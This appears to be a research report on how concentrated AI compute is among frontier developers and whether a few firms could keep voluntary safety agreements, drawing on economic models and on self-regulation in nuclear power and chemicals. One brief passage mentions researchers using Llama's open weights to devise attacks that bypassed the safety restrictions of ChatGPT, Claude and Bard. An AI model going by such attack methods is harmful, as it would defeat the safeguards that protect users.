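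OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates the number of chips from these figures, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time and the electricity that each type of server draws. A second method, based on reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gives almost the same estimate.

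The estimate for Google DeepMind involves much more guesswork. Epoch assumes that about 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running. Google has said that about half of its AI capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which comes to 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

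The medians and ranges in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is xAI's new name. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 9.9% |
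| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 100% | 38.3% |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The table also leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) explains that the institute started with the American companies it knew best.

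The last two columns show the same chips as shares of two different totals. If the five developers are the whole market, the squares of their shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, or 4.5 effective firms, which is highly concentrated by the merger standard. If the total is instead the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide, the same five contribute only about 325 points, because each share falls to 38% of its former size and its square to about 15%. The full world index would be higher than 325, but nobody has estimated how the other 62% divides among its users.

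These figures also depend on the world total of 16 million. The slower installation time reduces that total to 12 million, which would give the five 51% and a contribution of about 580 points. That somewhat overstates their share, since slower installation would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI says only that the five "probably" had less than half.

The better denominator depends on the purpose. A business that wants to use one of the best models cannot use the chips that rank Instagram posts instead, so the figure of 2,220 better reflects its options, though chip counts are only a rough substitute for sales. A newcomer that wants to build a competing model could in principle use almost any of the world's advanced chips, so the world total is the better denominator for that company, but it would probably have to rent them from one of a handful of owners.

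### From 20% to 80% in five years

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI offers what it calls a "naïve illustration" of how quickly that could change. Suppose the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

Share after n years = 20% × (4/3)ⁿ

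The two firms' combined share reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. If the firms were the same size, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to about 3,200, because each firm's share would quadruple and the HHI squares each share.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the two companies started with 15% of the world's compute, they would have about 63% after five years. But if they started with the original share and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. In the spring of 2026 there were reasons to expect at least one more year of rapid growth. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in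 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

But growth at that pace cannot last. Once two companies use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. For it to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The illustration is best read as showing that a share below half in 2025 does not guarantee a share below half in 2030.

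### Nvidia and its suppliers

Concentration is greater among the companies that design the chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPUs made up about 19%. These two shares alone give an HHI of more than 4,500, roughly what two equal firms would give. Buyers had even less choice than this suggests, because Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them until 2026.

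Nvidia faces some pressure because its largest customers buy enough to bargain, and Google and Amazon can use their own chips instead. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, claimed that OpenAI had cut its compute costs by about 30% before installing any of Google's TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them. Nvidia invests in neoclouds so that a few hyperscalers do not come to dominate its sales.

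Rival chip designers rely on the same suppliers, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD usually still depends on TSMC's factories. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, names TSMC, the memory maker SK Hynix and ASML, which makes chip-making equipment, as chokepoints. A stoppage at any of them could hold back the whole industry. None of these companies trains frontier models or deals with those models' users, so they are unlikely judges of whether a developer has kept a safety promise.

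### Developers that rent from their rivals

In 2025 OpenAI rented compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google also trains Gemini, which competes with both companies' models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI built before its merger with SpaceX, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October. Meta, which owns more compute than OpenAI rents, has contracted for more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

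The cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models. Amazon and Microsoft now offer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google sells Anthropic's Claude alongside Gemini, according to SemiAnalysis. The companies that host Claude reportedly received about $360 million from such sales in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue, in addition to what Anthropic paid them for computing. Under terms revised in April 2026, Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI when it sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud.

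Many of the suppliers also invest in AI developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both developers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest in Anthropic as well. Chip makers also help their customers borrow. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta planned to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

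### Whether a supplier would punish a developer

A developer that owns no chips is vulnerable to the company that supplies them. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana, which it reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, around 40% of the compute Anthropic used. If Amazon had cut Anthropic off for breaking a safety commitment, Anthropic would have struggled to replace that compute because chips were already scarce. Few customers or journalists could harm a developer that much so quickly. This counts against the claim that concentration weakens outside pressure on AI firms, since Amazon would have less power over Anthropic if there were hundreds of equally good suppliers.

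But cutting Anthropic off would also hurt Amazon. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium chips and may have used more than half of Amazon's installed Trainium2 capacity. Amazon would lose Anthropic's payments for compute and its own income from selling Claude, and its stake in Anthropic would fall in value. It could probably find other customers during a shortage, though perhaps not quickly for chips that few others use. A supplier tends to earn more from a developer that depends on it more, so it becomes more reluctant to punish the developer as its power to do so grows.

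A supplier that competes with its tenant, as SpaceX does with Anthropic, might be glad to see the tenant lose its computing capacity, but few people would believe it was acting for the sake of safety. A threat to cut off computing capacity would be more believable if the rental contract let an independent auditor decide whether the developer had broken its promise.

Much of the industry does not depend on a cloud provider that could threaten to cut off its compute. DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI accounted for 52% of the compute used by the five developers at the end of 2025, and each relied mostly on chips that its parent company owned. Only a chip maker could put similar pressure on them. If Nvidia stopped selling to Meta, Meta's existing chips would keep working, but its position would weaken quickly, because a company that adds no compute in a year when the world total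 grows 2.6-fold ends the year with 38% of its former share. However, Nvidia would lose a customer that brings in about 13% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia would have even less leverage over Google, which gets about three-quarters of its compute from its own TPUs.

OpenAI depends on outside cloud suppliers but has spread its risk by using several. It added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Any one supplier could raise OpenAI's costs or delay a project. To shut OpenAI down, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon would all have to refuse to serve it at the same time, and each would have a reason to keep its business while the others refused.

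## Whether a small number of firms can keep a safety agreement

AI developers have the same difficulty with safety rules that OpenAI's cloud suppliers would have in acting together to cut it off. Every developer might benefit if they all tested their models for longer, but each would benefit most if only its rivals did. A firm that benefits from others' restraint without exercising any itself is called a free rider.

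The strongest reply to the case against voluntary rules is that a handful of firms can deal with free riders where hundreds could not.

### Olson's argument for small groups

The economist Mancur Olson set out the general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He was interested in collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not that member helped to pay. If landowners lobby successfully for a tax rebate, for example, the rebate also goes to those who gave nothing to the campaign. A member will still pay for the good alone if its own gain exceeds the whole cost:

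F × V > C

Here V is the gain to the whole group, F is the member's fraction of that gain, and C is the cost. Suppose a new method of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and save the industry $600 million. If the industry had five equal firms, each would gain $120 million, so any of them would pay for the method alone, but if it had twenty, each would gain only $30 million and none would.

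Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the whole good alone. In an "intermediate" group nobody would do so, but each member notices when another stops contributing. A firm thinking of withdrawing must consider that the others may follow, and Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. In a very large group nobody notices one defection, so members contribute only if they face coercion or get a separate reward.

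The frontier developers are probably a privileged group for cheap goods, such as shared testing tools, and an intermediate one for expensive goods, such as a long pause. Even a privileged group spends less on a shared good than would be best for its members as a whole. If spending another $50 million on the detection method would save the industry a further $200 million, each of the five firms would save only $40 million, so none would fund the improvement alone.

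Some obstacles to an agreement remain even when there are few firms. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a few labs can easily find partners and observe violations, but they still have to agree on who owns the results of joint work, draw up contracts without revealing secrets, and build a way to verify each deal.

### How patient the firms must be

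Olson left open what happens in intermediate groups. Economists have a more definite condition for keeping price agreements, which firms are also tempted to break. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive this condition for firms that sell the same product at the same cost.

Suppose n firms keep the price high and share a total profit of π in each period, so that each earns π/n. Let δ be the weight they put on future profit: a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars today. A firm that keeps to the agreement for ever earns

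π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)]

A firm that cheats by charging slightly less takes the whole market and earns π once. The others then start a price war, and nobody makes any profit after that. Cooperation therefore lasts only if π / [n(1 − δ)] is at least π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Number of firms | Lowest weight on future profit | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
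| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5.3% |

The last column restates the condition for firms that discount the future only at the interest rate. As the number of firms grows, each has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose, and more of its rivals' customers to gain, if it breaks the agreement.

These thresholds give the small-group argument only limited support. If firms can respond to cheating within a month, the 5.3% threshold for twenty firms is about 85% a year, far more than large companies pay to borrow. In the simplest model, even twenty firms could therefore easily keep an agreement. Having only five firms matters when something else makes future profits less valuable or less certain. Meeting the threshold also shows only that cooperation is possible. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry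 will achieve it.

Applying any of this to safety is an analogy. A developer that skips a test does not capture every customer overnight, and its rivals can still make money if they skip the test too. A more general version of the condition uses three amounts: what a firm earns per period when everyone keeps the rule (k), what it earns while it alone breaks the rule (b), and what it earns after the rule collapses (r):

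δ ≥ (b − k) / (b − r)

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year under the rule, $14 billion in the year it cheats and $8 billion a year afterwards. The threshold is (14 − 10)/(14 − 8), or 0.67. If it could earn $9.5 billion a year afterwards, the threshold would be 0.89. The number of firms affects the threshold only if it changes these amounts, as it does in a price war, where one cheat can take everyone's customers.

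Firms may also be unwilling to punish a cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that firms must want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. A price war costs the punishers money, but developers that drop their own safety tests to punish a cheat may expose themselves to the disaster those tests are meant to prevent.

### Delay, inequality, entry and a decisive prize

The basic condition assumes that firms detect cheating immediately, are all the same size, face no new competitors and expect to compete indefinitely. The table changes one assumption at a time. The formulas for two firms come from Ivaldi and colleagues, and the last column applies the same reasoning to five firms.

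| Change to the basic model | Threshold for two firms | Threshold for five firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rivals take four periods to respond | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 10% chance per period that bad luck looks like cheating | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| The smallest firm has 10% of the market | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% chance per period of a new competitor | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10% chance per period that a breakthrough ends the contest | 0.56 | 0.89 |
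| The market grows by 50% each period | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A safety agreement is much harder to keep when firms are slow to respond to cheating. If a firm that cheats can keep its extra profit for T periods, the minimum discount factor (the value firms place on next period's profit relative to this period's) needed to sustain an agreement among n firms is (1 − 1/n)^(1/T). Five firms that take four periods to respond need almost as high a discount factor as twenty firms that respond after one.

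Firms may also be unable to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement. In one model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether it was unlucky or a rival undercut it. If it never retaliates, rivals will cheat and blame bad luck, so it has to start a price war even when nobody has cheated. With two firms, cooperation becomes impossible once the chance of demand vanishing reaches 50%. Similarly, when a rival's AI model suddenly improves, a developer might not know whether the rival had a clever idea or cut its safety testing short. Cheating is easier to identify from prompt information about each firm than from industry totals, which is an argument for independent auditors with access to every developer's tests.

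Unequal firms find it harder to keep an agreement because the smallest has the least to lose by breaking it. A firm with a share s of the profit must give future profit a weight of at least 1 − s for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 10% of the compute used by the five leading American developers, and OpenAI had 28%. If profits followed compute, SpaceXAI would need a weight of at least 0.90 and OpenAI 0.72.

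A more concentrated industry can therefore be worse at keeping an agreement. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000 and need a weight of 0.80. If one firm has 60% and four have 10% each, the HHI is 4,000 but the required weight rises to 0.90. Olson, however, thought inequality helped, because the largest member gains enough to pay for the collective good while the small ones free-ride. The two results apply to different goods. A dominant developer may well fund safety research that everyone can use, while the smallest developer remains the most likely to break an agreement to slow down.

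New competitors weaken an agreement even if they arrive only occasionally. They drive down profits whether or not anyone has cheated, so the existing firms have less to lose from a price war.

The chance of a decisive breakthrough may be the most serious problem for AI. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that one firm makes a breakthrough that drives the others out. The threshold of patience needed to sustain cooperation becomes (1 − 1/n) / (1 − ρ). For five firms, it passes 1 when ρ exceeds 20%, and no amount of patience is then enough. Ivaldi and colleagues assume that cheating does not affect who makes the breakthrough. In an AI race, breaking the rule could help a firm make the breakthrough first, which would make cooperation harder still.

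*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company advances one step per round if it develops safely and one and a half if it doesn't, though unsafe rounds raise its own risk of a setback. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that the race ends and the leader takes the prize. After five rounds, a company that has always been unsafe leads a careful rival by 7.5 steps to 5, and the rival may never get another chance to respond.

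Growth makes an agreement easier to keep, because a firm that cheats today puts larger profits at risk tomorrow. This favours cooperation in AI, where revenue has risen very fast, unless that growth attracts new competitors.

### A race with no agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

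Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly gains se/μ per unit from the better chance of winning. It also takes a greater risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is a fraction 1/n of them. Setting these equal gives

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if μ is at least en. Extra teams make each one less likely to win with its present level of safety, so each has less to lose by cutting it.

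The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for the total risk of disaster produce these results when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having fewer teams makes the race much safer here, but so does reducing enmity between them. For five teams, halving enmity reduces the risk in the first row from 60% to 20%. However, adding teams can make the race slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than taking risks, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team that doesn't need to cut corners.

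The finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous does not necessarily contradict the case for transparency, because these teams have no agreement to enforce. They learn how close their rivals are, and a leader with a strong competitor just behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. Members of an agreement need to know whether the others have kept the rule. An auditor could report whether a firm has kept a rule about testing without revealing how good its model is, but reporting on a rule about how fast to develop new capabilities would also reveal something about capability.

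### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises about safety to a model of a race between AI developers. Two developers choose repeatedly between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work, which carries a risk of losing everything they have gained. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the risk is between 33% and 78%, the two would do better if both worked safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work. At that speed, safe work prevails without any rule when the risk is above 78%, and both developers do better by taking the risk when it is below 33%.

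Han and colleagues model a race in which each developer can first offer to commit to safe work, and the commitment holds only if both agree. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that declined to commit faces no penalty. They find that this arrangement produces more safe work in the range of conflict than punishing all unsafe work does, and discourages risk-taking less where the risk is low.

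This is a serious argument for voluntary rules, but it applies to commitments that someone will punish a developer for breaking. It fits premise 2, that a voluntary rule needs an outside sanction, although here the other developer can supply it. The model also includes only developers' gains and losses. In the model, a disaster costs the careless developer its profits but does not harm the public, so the conclusion that low risks are worth taking may not hold for everyone else. The simulations use 100 players who copy whoever is doing well, which is very different from five companies that know one another.

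### Newer models of pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

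In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, below the fastest speed at which firms can develop new capabilities, which they set at 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let G be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race at full speed. Starting level with safety, they do at least as well by pacing as by racing if the effective yearly risk from racing is at least

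(1 − g) × G

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the risk has to be at least 5% a year for pacing to be better for the two firms together. Even then, each firm may still be tempted to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Public statements of support for pacing could matter in that middle range, because they might change those expectations.

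Each firm has a reason not to race ahead, because its rival would then race until it caught up, removing the advantage. But developers often have AI systems more capable than those they have released. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. The firms in this model also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so the pace that suits them may still be too fast for the public.

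Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. Gan models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains customers by arriving early, but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for all three. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Adding more labs to the model makes each one race harder.

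If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, so the industry gets part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of the 5% the model assumes, also helps less than a common pace. It leaves the chance of catastrophe at 53.6%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and concludes that its audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

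Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. More importantly, each lab in Gan's model chooses its research share once and keeps it, so it cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does. That threat makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A voluntary agreement's prospects therefore depend partly on whether developers can see and respond to one another's pace, which is easier when there are few of them.

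Vipra and Korinek also think that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor, and that a responsible monopolist could be safer than frantic competition. But large profits would give a few dominant firms more money for chips and researchers, so they might develop powerful models sooner. A more capable model with more uses can also go wrong in more ways. And firms that are able to agree on high safety standards could instead agree to keep them low. Vipra and Korinek warn that developers might evaluate one another's models and collude to make the evaluations lenient, though they knew of no such case in 2023.

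### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

All of this assumes that every leading firm joins the agreement, and some may not. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used about 74% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, and Meta and SpaceXAI used the rest.

Developers outside that group are not far behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by about four months. The gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and had widened slightly since October 2025.

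If the leaders paused and open-weight developers kept their usual pace, the open-weight developers would catch up in about four months. If the leaders slowed to half speed, it would take about eight. These figures are rough because open-weight developers learn from the leaders' work and might slow down too. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months, which is much longer than a four-month lead. A lead is useful for a shorter delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can pause until its rival draws level.

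Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, make many of the best-known open-weight models. The four-month figure does not measure how far behind China is, because it covers open-weight models from every country and leaves out any closed Chinese models. China's disadvantage in computing capacity is clearer. Even counting the highest estimate of smuggled chips, Chinese companies together held about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only about one and a half times as many as OpenAI alone used.

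*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival in another country. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors, and a company that wants to leave a voluntary agreement could make the same argument. Many of the formal models leave out this mixture of companies and states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may also include private firms and smaller countries.

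The damage a firm can do by staying out of an agreement depends on the kind of rule. Olson distinguished between benefits that any number of firms can share and benefits that are limited, so that one firm's gain is another's loss. If five developers share information about security flaws, a sixth that contributes nothing doesn't make the information less useful to them. But if the five agree to delay a profitable model, the sixth can take their customers. Price agreements have the same weakness, and Olson thought they usually needed every firm in the market to take part.

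Open-weight releases can also undo safeguards directly. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block dangerous requests to it, but cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. Vipra and Korinek cite an early case in which researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

Gan reaches a more favourable result for openness in the ideal case where every lab publishes its research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its own work added, so all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, releases come late and omit some of the research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

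Members of an agreement have few ways to punish a developer that never joined. They could jointly refuse to rent it computing capacity or sell it chips, if antitrust law allowed that, but the developer would still have the chips it already owned. The main outside limit on Chinese developers' access to chips is American export controls, which are public regulation.

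## What self-regulation achieved in nuclear power, chemicals and finance

Public agencies have also mattered in industries that regulate themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a scheme backed by a federal regulator, and many people regard it as a success. Chemical makers started one ten years later with no regulator backing it and no real penalties, and its members cleaned up no faster than other firms. The law requires stockbrokers to join their industry's scheme. The three schemes differ in how many firms took part, whether one firm's failure hurt the rest, who could see a breach, who could punish it and what public authority backed the rules.

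### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a panel, which recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of the several dozen utilities that owned or were building reactors joined.

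INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, so they know how a good plant runs. They watch the staff at work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at a private meeting. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, says the system works partly because of the grades, the confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates.

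The utilities had good reason to care about one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's classic study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had already stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year after Three Mile Island.

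Reactor owners also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks this "suicide pact" explains why the industry moved so quickly. But the cap on contributions in 1979 was $5 million per reactor (it is now above $150 million), far less than a long shutdown would have cost, so fear of losing permission to operate was probably the stronger motive. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney also points out that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

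Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

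American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, give INPO part of the credit because it combines thorough monitoring with strong incentives. It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself, since a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity.

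INPO's visits also failed to reveal serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. They found it during an inspection that the NRC had demanded but had let the company postpone by several weeks.

The industry has since tried to take over some of the regulator's work. In 2017 an NRC working group proposed cutting the hours its staff spent on engineering inspections by 8–15%. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017), the industry wanted to replace those inspections with self-assessments and report the results to the agency. The Union, a long-standing critic of nuclear safety standards, objected that the inspections find hidden faults that other checks miss. INPO's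 success could therefore weaken the public regulator on which it partly depended. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman William Reilly wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash, who studied self-regulatory codes, observes that trade associations impose them on members mainly in industries that the public thinks unsafe or untrustworthy.

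The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and a company could comply by cutting its use of office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

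King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with all the other chemical firms in the data.

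A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released × toxicity weight)

Each chemical's weight is one divided by the number of pounds a plant can spill before it must report an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, the study then calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. Plants scored as dirty if they emitted more than this and clean if they emitted less. The score makes it possible to compare a large paint factory with a small one, and it judges paint factories against each other rather than against makers of industrial gases.

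Firms that were larger, well known or focused on chemicals were more likely to belong, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members' plants were also dirtier than similar plants elsewhere. King and Lenox think such firms may have joined for protection, because being able to point to membership would make a company look less negligent after an accident.

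Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the typical variation between firms in yearly improvement. King and Lenox also compared each plant, and each firm, only with itself over time. The gap shrank for plants and grew for firms, but was no longer statistically significant in either case. This test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect. They conclude that the programme probably didn't help, but are much less sure that it did harm.

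Absolute emissions followed a similar pattern. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented Responsible Care as a success.

The study's models explain only about 2–7% of the variation in improvement among firms and plants. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. The study measured routine pollution, but several of the codes dealt with accidents, transport or relations with neighbours.

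A later study with different methods, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a more negative conclusion. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this amounts to losing nearly four years of normal progress. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins, it used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't directly affect how much its plants pollute.

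### Outside certification of chemical plants

King and Lenox suspected that the scheme lacked an "informed outsider" who could inspect members and expose or punish the bad ones. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from outside auditors. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping to improve the scheme.

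Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but two studies of different outcomes make a large one unlikely.

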